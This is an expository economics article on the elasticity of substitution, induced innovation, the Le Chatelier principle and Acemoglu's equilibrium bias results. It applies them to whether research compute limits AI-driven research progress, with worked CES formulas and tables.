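# Equilibrium factor bias and why long-run elasticities of substitution exceed short-run ones

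## Elasticity of substitution, factor bias and the two inputs of AI research

Equilibrium factor bias is the tendency of technology to shift in favour of an input that has become more abundant. It helps explain why firms replace one input with another more easily in the long run than in the short run. When an input becomes plentiful, a firm first uses more of it with its existing methods. Later the firm changes those methods, which usually leads it to use even more of the input. Economists have studied the subject since the 1930s, mostly for labour, capital and energy.

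The same question now arises in AI research, where the two main inputs are cognitive labour (the thinking that people or AI systems do) and research compute (the computing power used to run experiments). AI systems are making cognitive labour much more plentiful. If research compute does not grow too, does progress hit a ceiling, and does that ceiling rise once laboratories change their methods?

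*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes the sceptical argument. Machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and past a certain point extra researchers have no compute left to run more. Forethought does not accept that conclusion, partly because it expects methods to change. Both positions depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

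### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

An isoquant is a curve that joins all the combinations of two inputs that yield the same output. For example, a laboratory might make the same progress with many researchers and few chips as with few researchers and many chips, so both combinations would lie on one isoquant. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other input held fixed. At any point on the isoquant, the slope equals the ratio of the two marginal products. A firm that minimises its costs chooses the combination where this ratio equals the ratio of the two input prices.

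The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent, with methods fixed. If compute becomes twice as expensive relative to labour and σ = 0.5, the ratio of compute to labour falls by about 29 per cent, so spending on compute rises relative to spending on labour. With σ = 2, the ratio falls by 75 per cent, so compute's share of the budget shrinks. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

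Most of the debate about compute bottlenecks relies on a production function whose elasticity of substitution is the same at every input ratio. Economists call it the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the research institute Epoch, Forethought's Davidson, and Whitfill and Wu all framed the problem this way. With K for research compute, L for cognitive labour and Y for effective research effort, the function is

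Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ, between zero and one, measures how much compute matters at the starting point. Forethought states its results in terms of ρ, while Whitfill and Wu (2025) use σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* A negative ρ is equivalent to a σ below one.

The function has three special cases. At σ = 0 it becomes the Leontief function, in which the inputs work only in fixed proportions and the isoquant has a right-angled corner. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^γ L^(1−γ), in which each input keeps a constant share of the budget whatever the prices. As σ goes to infinity, the isoquant approaches a straight line, and one input can replace the other without limit.

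Many empirical studies report how demand for an input responds to its own price, so σ often has to be worked out from that figure. Let s be compute's share of total cost, and let its price rise by one per cent while output stays the same. Cost minimisation lowers the ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. To stay on the isoquant, the laboratory must make up the lost compute with labour. Under cost minimisation a one per cent change in an input changes output by that input's cost share, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show for research spending. The fall in compute times s must therefore equal the rise in labour times (1 − s). Solving the two conditions together gives

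own-price elasticity at fixed output = −(1 − s)σ.

If s is two thirds and σ is 0.5, a one per cent rise in the price of compute cuts its use by only 0.17 per cent. So a weak response to price can mean either that σ is low or that the input already accounts for most of the budget.

### The ceiling

Set both inputs to one at the start, so that output is also one and L counts multiples of today's labour. Keep compute at one and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative and the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Only compute's term survives, and output approaches γ^(1/ρ). Written with σ, the largest possible increase is

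ceiling = γ^(−σ/(1−σ)).

If σ is one or more, output has no ceiling and keeps growing as long as labour does. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with compute fixed and γ = 0.5, the value Forethought assumes.

| σ | ρ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
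| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.00 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Small differences in σ just below one greatly change the ceiling on output, but they barely affect output when labour is only moderately more plentiful. If labour doubles, output rises by a factor of 1.40 at σ = 0.83 and 1.41 at σ = 1. Forethought objects that empirical estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only by a factor of about two, and it calls extrapolating from there to several orders of magnitude heroic. The calculation supports this objection, since it would scarcely be possible to distinguish a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling using output data from such a narrow range.

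The ceiling also depends on γ, which Forethought treats as less important than ρ. That is hard to defend when σ is near 1. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32 if γ is 0.5, about 410 if γ is 0.3, and 6 if γ is 0.7. In principle γ is observable, since it equals compute's share of cost when both inputs are set to one. But Cunningham and colleagues say the split of laboratories' research budgets is one of the biggest unknowns in the field. They cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour had the same share of all research spending, γ would be two thirds and the ceiling at σ = 0.83 would be just under 8.

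The ceiling applies to research effort, but progress also depends on other things. In the model of Whitfill and Wu, algorithms improve at the rate θA^φ F^λ, where A is the current quality of algorithms, F is the CES function above and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work in parallel. The exponent φ describes whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. When σ is below one, F is bounded, so growth can become explosive only if φ exceeds one. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off the same explosion on their own. When σ is above one, explosive growth requires only the weaker condition φ + λ > 1. A high elasticity therefore removes one obstacle to explosive growth, but ideas may still become harder to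 find faster than research effort grows.

### Augmenting and biased technology

A factor-augmenting technology has the same effect on output as multiplying the quantity of one input. For example, if a laboratory learns to get the same information from half the computation, the effect is the same as doubling its compute. The CES function then uses A_K·K in place of K and A_L·L in place of L, where A_K and A_L measure how far technology augments compute and labour.

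Bias is a different property. Relative bias is the effect of a technology on one input's marginal product relative to the other's, and absolute bias is its effect on the input's own marginal product. Acemoglu (2005), in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, derives the link between augmentation and relative bias. For compute and labour his formula is

MP_K / MP_L = [γ/(1 − γ)] · (A_K/A_L)^((σ−1)/σ) · (K/L)^(−1/σ),

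where MP stands for marginal product. The sign of the middle exponent depends on σ. Above one, a technology that augments compute raises compute's relative marginal product. Below one it lowers it, so that a compute-augmenting technology is biased towards labour. Acemoglu complains that applied work sometimes confuses the two properties.

The following figures show the effect of doubling A_K. Both inputs stay at 1 and γ is 0.5, so output is 1 and each marginal product is 0.50 before the change.

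| σ | Output | MP of compute | MP of labour | Compute's MP relative to labour's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 1.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.41 |

When σ = 0.5, effectively doubling the laboratory's compute makes labour the scarce input and lowers the marginal product of another chip. When σ = 0.83, the same change raises compute's marginal product, but by a smaller proportion than labour's, so the relative bias is towards labour while the absolute bias is towards compute.

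The distinction determines which new methods raise the ceiling. If σ is below one, doubling A_K doubles the ceiling because the same compute does twice the work, while doubling A_L does not change it because it only adds to an input that is already abundant. A laboratory with plenty of AI researchers and few chips therefore gains most from methods that use less compute, such as stopping failing experiments early or learning from smaller ones. These methods augment compute and, when σ is below one, are labour-biased.

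### Short run and long run

In the theory, methods are fixed in the short run, and the long run is when firms or inventors have chosen them again. Neither has a fixed length. Acemoglu compares his results with the Le Chatelier principle, a theorem about a firm's demand for inputs. The theorem's short-run demand curve holds the quantities of other inputs constant, while its long-run curve lets them all adjust. Technology can be treated as another input that adjusts only in the long run.

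The long-run elasticity, σ_L, is the elasticity of substitution once technology has adjusted to the new input ratio. It can differ from σ even if the CES function for given methods never changes. Suppose σ is below one and laboratories raise A_K whenever labour becomes more plentiful. Each increase in labour then also raises the effective quantity of compute, and output responds as if the two inputs were easier to substitute. With γ at 0.5, a laboratory whose σ is 0.5 can at most double its research effort by adding labour alone. If its σ_L were 0.83, the limit would be a 32-fold increase, and if σ_L were one or above, there would be no limit. Acemoglu proves that, where all technologies are factor-augmenting, a larger supply of an input induces technology that favours it. How strongly technology responds depends on the cost of redirecting it.

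Forethought makes a similar case for AI research, drawing on a hypothesis by the growth economist Charles Jones (2003). At first, limited capital constrains what an influx of labour can produce, but later people invent production processes that suit the new balance of inputs. In manufacturing that may take years or decades. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in "days or weeks". This is a conjecture, and the change could be slower because a laboratory may have to test a new research method with experiments, which need the scarce input. Formal work on AI research has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change, the theory of how inventors choose which input to favour, among the extensions still to be made to their model.

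### Compute for experiments and compute for AI workers

The word "compute" covers several inputs with different roles in the argument. Training compute produces the models a laboratory releases. Research compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call experimental compute, runs the experiments researchers learn from. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for the laboratory itself. When a laboratory uses inference compute to run AI systems that write code or design experiments, that compute supplies cognitive labour and belongs in L.

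Whitfill and Wu write total labour, L, as H + A·K_inf/c, where H is human labour, K_inf is inference compute, c is the compute that one AI worker needs, and A is again the quality of algorithms. Doubling A doubles the number of AI workers on the same chips, so a laboratory can get far more labour without more hardware. It could also move chips from experiments to AI workers, but then K would fall as L rose, and the ceiling formula would not apply because it holds K constant.

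The distinction also limits a thought experiment that Forethought uses to argue that labour could in principle replace compute entirely. With unlimited AI workers, some could simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though Forethought grants that this is not feasible in practice. AI workers themselves run on chips, so the simulation would presumably use far more inference compute than the research compute it saved.

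The boundary between the two inputs is easy to miss in company statistics. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a product announcement from July, reports that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The starting share therefore cannot have exceeded one per cent. OpenAI counts this inference as research compute, but it is labour in the CES function. OpenAI also cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

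OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute had also grown significantly, so we cannot tell from this whether labour has been replacing compute. OpenAI expects compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish.

Cognitive labour also consists of different kinds of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that only humans can do and tasks that AI can do, and treats them as complements. Its elasticity measures substitution between these tasks, so it cannot be used as the value of σ between labour and research compute. A laboratory could be held back by human-only tasks and by a shortage of compute at the same time.

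Even the size of K is in dispute. Whitfill and Wu use a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and apply that ratio to every firm and year in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025), of Epoch, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the 90 per cent includes all training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. Cunningham and colleagues found no usable data on the share of research spending that goes to the inference compute laboratories use for their own research.

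## Induced innovation and the Le Chatelier principle, from 1932

Economists have explained in two ways why firms substitute more in the long run. Hicks and his successors asked whether a change in prices alters what people invent. Samuelson proved that a firm responds more to a price change when it can adjust more of its decisions, even if no one invents anything.

### Hicks on dear inputs and invention

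Hicks (1932) introduced the elasticity of substitution in *The Theory of Wages* to determine whether an input's share of national income rises when its supply grows. It does if the elasticity exceeds one. In the chapter that contains this rule, *Distribution and Economic Progress*, Hicks then asked what the elasticity depends on. If capital becomes cheaper relative to labour, production shifts towards goods that require more capital, and firms adopt known methods that were previously unprofitable. The new prices also prompt people to look for new methods that use more capital and less labour. Hicks counted all these responses in a single elasticity, so his concept is closer to σ_L than to σ.

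Hicks called a change in relative prices "a spur to invention", particularly invention that saves the input that has become more expensive. He used this idea to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour, when he found it hard to name important ones beyond wireless that saved capital. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive and gave inventors a reason to save it. By "labour-saving" Hicks meant an invention that raises capital's marginal product relative to labour's, which is a relative bias towards capital. He called inventions that respond to prices "induced" and all others "autonomous", and assumed that autonomous inventions favour neither input on average. Induced inventions would then account for the surplus of labour-saving ones. Hicks claimed only that the facts did not contradict this account, and he had no independent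 way to tell the two kinds of invention apart.

Some induced inventions pay only because prices have changed. Suppose a machine costs £12 a day and replaces one worker. Nobody would use it at a daily wage of £10, but it pays at £13. Hicks saw that inventing such a machine makes it easier to adjust to the new wage, and so raises the elasticity of substitution. A machine that costs £9 a day would have paid at the old wage too, had anyone known of it. He thought inventions like the £9 machine were less common, but they were the only kind he considered dangerous to labour's real income.

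Hicks also expected the elasticity to fall if invention stopped, because firms use up the best applications of capital as it accumulates. Invention can offset the decline, perhaps indefinitely, but this gets harder as capital grows. Hicks used the statistician Arthur Bowley's figures for Britain, which showed property's share of home-produced income falling from about 34 per cent in 1880 to about 31 per cent in 1913. Capital had probably grown faster than labour over that period, so he inferred an elasticity somewhat below one. He admitted that applying the theory to history was largely guesswork. The inference is also uncertain because a run of inventions that favoured labour would have lowered property's share whatever the elasticity.

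### The total-cost objection

In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), W. E. G. Salter denied that firms care which input an invention saves. A firm wants to lower its total cost, so when wages rise it welcomes any saving, and a pound saved on machinery is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. Paul Samuelson took the same view. Under competition, firms also hire each input until its marginal product equals its price, so no input is expensive relative to what its last unit produces.

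The objection rules out any special preference for saving the more expensive input, but prices can still influence invention because they determine how much each saving is worth. Suppose two research projects cost the same. One would save 10 hours of labour a day and the other 11 hours of machine time, and an hour of either costs £1. The firm picks the machine project. If the wage rises to £1.20, the labour project would save £12 a day and the machine project £11, so the firm picks the labour project even though it cares only about total cost.

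*The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* builds a general model on this basis. An innovator divides spending among several research activities to maximise the total saving in variable costs minus the cost of the research. If every activity has diminishing returns in the savings of all inputs, the innovator has exactly one best plan, and we can work out how it changes with input prices. The direction of invention then depends on both what each project costs and what it saves. A theory of induced innovation therefore needs a description of the technology menu, and economists proposed two in the 1960s.

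### Kennedy's frontier and Ahmad's curve

Charles Kennedy (1964), in *Induced Bias in Innovation and the Theory of Distribution*, described the menu as a frontier of rates. Each year a firm can cut the labour it needs per unit of output by some percentage, and the capital it needs by another. Faster progress on one means slower progress on the other. Write a_L and a_K for these rates, and s_L and s_K for the shares of labour and capital in total cost. Unit cost then falls at the rate

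s_L·a_L + s_K·a_K.

A firm that cares only about total cost chooses the point on the frontier where this sum is largest. For example, let the frontier be a quarter-circle, a_L² + a_K² = 9, with both rates in per cent a year. If labour and capital each make up half of cost, the firm saves 2.1 per cent a year on each. If labour makes up two thirds, the firm saves 2.7 per cent on labour and 1.3 per cent on capital.

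Kennedy's model meets Salter's objection but changes Hicks's claim, because invention depends on an input's share of cost rather than its price. A higher wage therefore steers invention towards saving labour only if σ is below one. If σ is above one, labour's share falls and firms turn to saving capital.

The model also implies that σ_L is exactly one whenever σ is below one. If the labour force suddenly grows, labour's share of cost falls, so firms direct more of their invention at saving capital. Saving capital has the same effect as adding capital, which raises labour's share again. The process stops only when both shares are back where they began. In the long run, the ratio of the inputs has changed but their shares have not, which means the elasticity is one. If σ is above one, the same process drives the shares further and further from where they started.

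*On the Theory of Induced Invention* (Syed Ahmad, 1966) described the menu as the set of techniques a firm could develop with a given research effort, each with its own isoquant. Ahmad called the curve that envelops these isoquants from below the innovation possibility curve. The firm finds the cheapest point on the curve at current prices and develops the technique whose isoquant touches the curve there. After that, it can only move along that isoquant until it does more research. If wages rise, it first substitutes as far as its existing technique allows, then chooses a different technique when it next does research.

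A simple case shows how much the envelope can differ from the isoquants that form it. Suppose every technique uses its inputs in fixed proportions, and for each positive t there is a technique that makes a unit of output from t units of capital and 1/t units of labour. The technique with t = 2, for example, needs 2 units of capital and half a unit of labour. With any one technique, σ is zero. But the corners of the unit isoquants all lie on the curve K·L = 1, which is an isoquant of a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ_L is one.

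William Nordhaus (1973), in *Some Skeptical Thoughts on the Theory of Induced Innovation*, objected that the theory did not explain where the frontier came from. Kennedy's firms receive a given amount of progress each year without paying for it. Nobody decides how much to spend on research or earns anything from the results, and the frontier stays the same however far firms have already gone in one direction. The result that σ_L equals one depends on that last assumption. If saving capital gets harder as firms do more of it, invention stops before the shares are fully restored, and σ_L lies between σ and one. From 1998 Acemoglu derived the direction of invention from inventors' profits and concluded, contrary to the usual reading of Hicks, that technology tends to favour the abundant input.

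### Samuelson's proof

Samuelson published the Le Chatelier principle in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), naming it after the French chemist because he had noticed the same mathematical structure in thermodynamics. Under the principle, which does not require a theory of invention, a firm's demand for an input responds at least as strongly to that input's price when the firm can adjust its other inputs as when it cannot.

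A firm employs labour L at a wage w, uses capital K, and sells its output at a price of one. In the long run it chooses both inputs, and its maximum profit is π(w). In the short run its capital is fixed at K₀, the most profitable amount at the starting wage w₀, and its maximum profit is π_S(w).

1. In the long run the firm could always keep its capital at K₀. Being free to change it cannot lower profit, so π(w) ≥ π_S(w) at every wage.
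2. At the starting wage the firm would choose K₀ anyway, so π(w₀) = π_S(w₀).
3. The gap between the two, G(w) = π(w) − π_S(w), is therefore never negative and equals zero at w₀. It has a minimum there, so its second derivative at w₀ is zero or positive.
4. If the wage rises by a penny, the firm loses a penny on each unit of labour it employs. Any small change it then makes to its inputs has a negligible effect on profit, because the quantities were already the best ones. So dπ/dw = −L and dπ_S/dw = −L_S, where L_S is labour demand with capital at K₀.
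5. Differentiating once more gives G″(w₀) = −dL/dw + dL_S/dw ≥ 0. Both derivatives of labour demand are negative, so the long-run response, dL/dw, is at least as large in size as the short-run response, dL_S/dw.

The proof works whether capital replaces labour or makes it more productive. A firm with a quadratic production function illustrates this. Each extra unit of an input lowers that input's own marginal product by one and changes the other input's marginal product by b. If the wage rises by one and capital cannot change, the firm cuts labour by one unit. If capital can change, it changes by b times the change in labour, which then changes labour by b times the change in capital. Each round of adjustment is b² times the one before, so the total cut in labour is 1/(1 − b²). This is 1.33 units whether b is 0.5 or −0.5, because the firm reduces its capital in the first case and buys more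 in the second, and either change lowers the marginal product of labour.

### From inputs to techniques

The same argument applies if the firm's technique, rather than its capital, is fixed in the short run. Suppose a laboratory must produce a given output from compute and labour. Its lowest cost with a free choice of technique is never above its lowest cost with the old technique, and the two are equal at the starting prices. By the same steps, a small rise in the price of compute reduces compute use at least as much when the laboratory can change its technique as when it cannot. The own-price elasticity at fixed output is −(1 − s)σ, where s is compute's share of cost. At the starting point, s is the same whether or not the technique can change, so σ_L ≥ σ.

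One can see the result in a diagram too. The long-run isoquant is the envelope of the isoquants of all available techniques, as in Ahmad's curve. It touches the current technique's isoquant at the starting point and lies on or inside it everywhere else, because the current technique is always one of the options. Two curves that touch in this way have the same slope at that point, and the inner one bends no more sharply. To relate the bend to the elasticity, write an isoquant as L = g(K), and let m be the size of its slope. Then

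σ = m(mK + L) / (K·L·g″),

where g″, the second derivative of g, measures the bend. At the point where the isoquants touch, K, L and m are the same for both, so only g″ can differ. If the short-run isoquant bends twice as sharply there, σ_L is twice σ.

The inequality does not determine the size of the difference between σ_L and σ, which depends on the menu of techniques. If the menu contains only one technique, the two isoquants coincide and σ_L equals σ. With the fixed-proportion techniques above, σ is zero and σ_L is one. A laboratory whose σ is 0.5 could therefore have a σ_L of 0.5, 0.83 or 2 without violating the principle.

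The argument also relies on a single decision-maker choosing both the technique and the inputs with the same aim, which may not hold for research. If inventors choose the technology for their own profit while other firms choose the inputs, there may be no common profit function to apply the argument to, and an economy can then behave in ways that a single firm cannot.

The firm can also adopt any technique on the menu at no cost. If a new technique costs money to develop, a small change in prices may not justify developing it. Development costs also conflict with the assumption of constant returns, under which doubling all inputs doubles output and one isoquant describes production at every scale. A laboratory pays to develop a method only once, however much it uses the method. A large laboratory may therefore find a new method worthwhile when a small one does not, and the two would have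 different long-run elasticities at the same prices.

Finally, the proof compares responses to a very small change in price. It concerns the bend of two curves at a single point.

### Large price changes

Samuelson acknowledged in a postscript written in 1965 that his principle could fail for large changes. Suppose a firm has an order for one unit of output, worth £9. Two workers can make it by hand, or one worker can make it with a machine that costs £3. At a wage of £2, the firm employs two workers and no machine, since that costs £4 instead of £5. In the short run, it cannot get a machine.

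| Wage | Workers employed, short run | Workers employed, long run |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 2 | 2 |
| £4 | 2 | 1 |
| £5 | 0 | 1 |
| £7 | 0 | 0 |

If the wage rises to £4, the principle holds, because the firm keeps both workers at first and later replaces one with a machine. If the wage rises to £5, two workers would cost £10, so the firm turns the order down and employs nobody. Once it can get a machine, it can fill the order for £8 and takes one worker back. Employment falls by two in the short run but by only one in the long run.

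The principle fails here because the machine changes from a substitute for labour to a complement. It can replace one of two workers, but a single remaining worker produces nothing without it. *Lecture 6*, a set of course notes from the University of Wisconsin, describes a similar pattern in industry, where machines can replace workers over some range but a factory still needs a few skilled people to maintain the machines.

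Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended Samuelson's result to large price changes by assuming that the inputs are either complements throughout or substitutes throughout. Inputs are complements in this sense if they raise each other's marginal product, and substitutes if they lower it. If the relation never changes sign, each round of adjustment pushes labour demand in the same direction, however far the wage has moved. Their version also applies to many maximisation problems outside demand theory.

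Inputs can be gross substitutes and still be complements in the sense of Milgrom and Roberts. In the CES function with constant returns, each input raises the marginal product of the other at any finite σ, so inputs with σ = 2 are both. *Lecture 6* shows that under diminishing returns, where doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2^a with a below one, the inputs are complements if a exceeds ρ, or equivalently if σ < 1/(1 − a). With a = 0.8, that includes every σ below 5. Since the sign of each input's effect on the other's marginal product is the same at all quantities, a firm with two inputs and a CES function obeys the Le Chatelier principle for price changes of any size.

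The principle can still fail when a laboratory chooses between techniques. Suppose its old method produces Y = √(K·L) units of output from K units of compute and L units of labour, and a new method needs exactly 0.5 units of compute and 1.6 units of labour per unit of output. Labour costs 1 per unit, and the laboratory must produce one unit of output.

| Price of compute | Compute used, old method only | Compute used, free choice of method |
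|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

At a price of 2 the new method saves compute, as the principle would suggest. At a price of 6 it still costs less than the old method, 4.6 against 4.9, but it lets the laboratory replace less of its compute with labour. Over this larger price change, substitution is therefore weaker when the laboratory is free to change its method. This matters for AI research because AI systems may make cognitive labour cheaper by orders of magnitude, far outside the range where the small-change result is reliable.

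The effect of a new method on output is easier to predict than its effect on demand. A laboratory that can choose between the old method and a new one gets at least as much output from the same compute and labour as one that must keep the old method. So if compute is fixed and labour grows without limit, new methods cannot lower the ceiling on research effort, even where they reduce the measured elasticity.

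With only two inputs that are substitutes, one can restore the reinforcing pattern by counting a cut in capital as the move that goes with more labour. *Lecture 6* shows that this doesn't work for three inputs that are all substitutes for one another, such as labour, capital and electricity. When the wage rises, the firm uses less labour and so wants more capital, but it also wants more electricity, which makes capital less useful. Its use of capital may therefore rise or fall. The same could happen in AI research if human researchers, AI workers and experimental compute all lower each other's marginal products. Samuelson's result for small changes still holds, because his proof applies to any number of inputs.

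### Adjustment costs and the path of adjustment

In the versions of Samuelson and of Milgrom and Roberts, a firm can either change an input freely or not change it at all. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025), in *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle*, replaced this with a cost of adjustment. Let x be the list of the firm's decisions, x₀ its starting point, and θ the outside conditions, such as prices. In the short run the firm maximises

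F(x, θ) − C(x − x₀),

where F is profit before adjustment costs and C is the cost of moving away from x₀. In the long run it maximises F alone. The only requirement on C is that it be monotone, which means that moving any one decision closer to its starting value never raises the cost. Quadratic costs, fixed costs and costs that differ between increases and cuts all qualify. The earlier version by Milgrom and Roberts is the special case in which each decision costs either nothing or an infinite amount to change.

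The theorem also assumes that the decisions reinforce each other and that the change in conditions favours higher values of them. Some best short-run choice then lies between the starting point and the long-run choice. The proof takes a short-run choice that exceeds the long-run one in some decision and trims the excess. The trimmed choice is a smaller adjustment, so it costs no more. It also earns at least as much. If the excess raised earnings in the short-run choice, it would also raise them when added to the long-run choice, because the decisions reinforce each other. But the long-run choice is already the best.

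For a firm with two inputs, a lower wage raises employment at once and raises it further later. Capital rises if the inputs are complements and falls if they are substitutes. Dekel and colleagues point out that this holds whether or not labour is cheaper to adjust than capital, whereas earlier work had assumed flexible labour and fixed capital. This makes the result easier to apply to AI research, where we do not know whether laboratories can change their staff, chips or methods most quickly.

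The requirement on costs is mild, but it can fail when firms must make changes in large steps. In an example by Dekel and colleagues, a firm starts at 0 and its new optimum is 2, but at first any increase must be at least 3. The firm jumps to 3 because that is closer to the optimum than 0. In the long run it falls to 2, so the short-run response is larger. A laboratory that could expand its hardware only by a whole data centre at a time might overshoot in the same way.

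Dekel and colleagues then let a forward-looking firm adjust over many periods. Adjustment costs may vary from period to period, and outside conditions may vary between their old and new values. Under the same assumptions, the firm has a best path that never leaves the range between its starting point and the new optimum. But it could still move forwards and then partly back within that range, so these assumptions alone do not guarantee a larger response at longer horizons.

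Ruling out reversals requires several more assumptions. Conditions change once and for all, and the cost function is the same in every period. The total cost of adjustment is the sum of separate costs for each decision. The decisions also have to reinforce each other in the stronger sense that raising one never reduces the profit from raising another. There is then a best path along which the firm has adjusted at least as much at any later date as at any earlier one. The assumptions about separate costs and stronger reinforcement hold automatically if the firm makes only one decision. A laboratory that changes its methods and its hardware together makes at least two. If new hardware makes a new method cheaper to introduce, the costs are not separate and the result does not apply.

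AI labour is also becoming cheaper year by year rather than in a single step. Dekel and colleagues also cover this case, provided each period's decision-maker considers only that period. If conditions move steadily in one direction, such decision-makers have an equilibrium path that never reverses direction, even without the assumption of separate costs. They may adjust more slowly than a forward-looking firm.

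How quickly a firm adjusts depends on the shape of its adjustment costs. If each further step costs more than the last, the firm tends to move gradually. If any change carries a fixed cost, it may wait and then move in one jump. Forethought's suggestion that AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks therefore implies that these costs would be small.

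## Relative bias: Acemoglu's result for factor-augmenting technologies, 1998 to 2007

Between 1998 and 2007, Acemoglu worked out the gap between σ_L and σ for menus of only factor-augmenting technologies. In his models, inventors develop the technology and other firms use it.

### A puzzle about skilled workers

The number of educated workers grew considerably in the twentieth century. If technology had stayed the same, this should have lowered their wages relative to those of other workers. But technology had favoured skilled workers for about sixty years, according to evidence from Autor, Katz and Krueger that Acemoglu cites. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, unskilled workers moved into British cities in large numbers, and new technologies often replaced skilled workers.

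In *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998), Acemoglu proposed that the growing supply of skilled workers had itself made technology favour them. In his model, skilled and unskilled workers use different technologies, and research firms improve whichever is more profitable. When the number of skilled workers rises, their relative wage falls at first. It then recovers as research firms turn to the technologies skilled workers use, and may end up higher than it began.

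Two effects determine which technologies are most profitable to invent. The market-size effect makes technologies for the abundant input more profitable, because more of that input can use them. The price effect raises the profit from technologies for the scarce input, because goods made with that input sell for more.

### How technology responds to supply

Acemoglu gives an example with a single period, which leaves out the growth of his earlier models but keeps their main results. The economy has fixed supplies of two inputs, Z and L, which could be skilled and unskilled workers. Output is a CES function of the augmented inputs:

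Y = [γ(A_Z·Z)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)(A_L·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

A research firm develops the technologies A_Z and A_L, at a total cost of

η_Z·A_Z^(1+δ) + η_L·A_L^(1+δ).

The constants η_Z and η_L measure how expensive each technology is. The exponent δ is the menu curvature. If A_Z/A_L rises by one per cent, the marginal cost of augmenting Z rises by δ per cent relative to that of augmenting L.

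The research firm maximises output minus this cost. A public research body would do the same if it wanted to maximise net output. In Acemoglu's model, a monopolist does so because it sells machines that embody the technology and earns an amount proportional to Y from them. The response to a change in supply then follows in three steps.

1. One more unit of A_Z adds γ·Z^((σ−1)/σ)·A_Z^(−1/σ)·Y^(1/σ) to output and (1 + δ)·η_Z·A_Z^δ to cost. At the best choice the two are equal, and the same holds for A_L.
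2. Dividing the condition for A_Z by the condition for A_L removes Y and leaves [γ/(1 − γ)]·(Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)·(A_Z/A_L)^(−1/σ) = (η_Z/η_L)·(A_Z/A_L)^δ.
3. Solving for the ratio of technologies gives A_Z/A_L = constant × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/(1+σδ)).

A one per cent rise in Z/L therefore changes A_Z/A_L by (σ − 1)/(1 + σδ) per cent. In step 2, the exponent on Z/L is 1 − 1/σ, where the 1 is the market-size effect and the −1/σ is the price effect. Research augments the abundant input if σ is above one, because the market-size effect is then larger than the price effect, and the scarce input if σ is below one.

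The prices of the two inputs, w_Z and w_L, equal their marginal products, so Acemoglu's formula for the relative marginal product of compute and labour applies here with Z in place of compute. With technology fixed, a one per cent rise in Z/L lowers the relative price of Z by 1/σ per cent. The new technology changes that price by (σ − 1)/σ times the change in A_Z/A_L, which comes to

(σ − 1)² / [σ(1 + σδ)].

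The numerator is a square, so this term is never negative, and the example always has weak relative bias. If σ is below one, research augments L, but augmenting L then raises the relative marginal product of Z, so the two reversals cancel. Hicks's expectation that invention would save the more expensive input therefore fails for relative bias, although Acemoglu notes that it holds for augmentation when σ is below one.

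Adding the effect of technology to the direct effect of supply gives the long-run slope of the relative price:

−1/σ + (σ − 1)² / [σ(1 + σδ)] = (σ − 2 − δ)/(1 + σδ).

The next table shows what happens when Z doubles and L stays the same, with δ = 1. Each figure is a multiple of the starting value.

| σ | A_Z/A_L | Relative price of Z, technology fixed | Effect of new technology on that price | Relative price of Z, long run |
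|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 1.37 | 1.15 |

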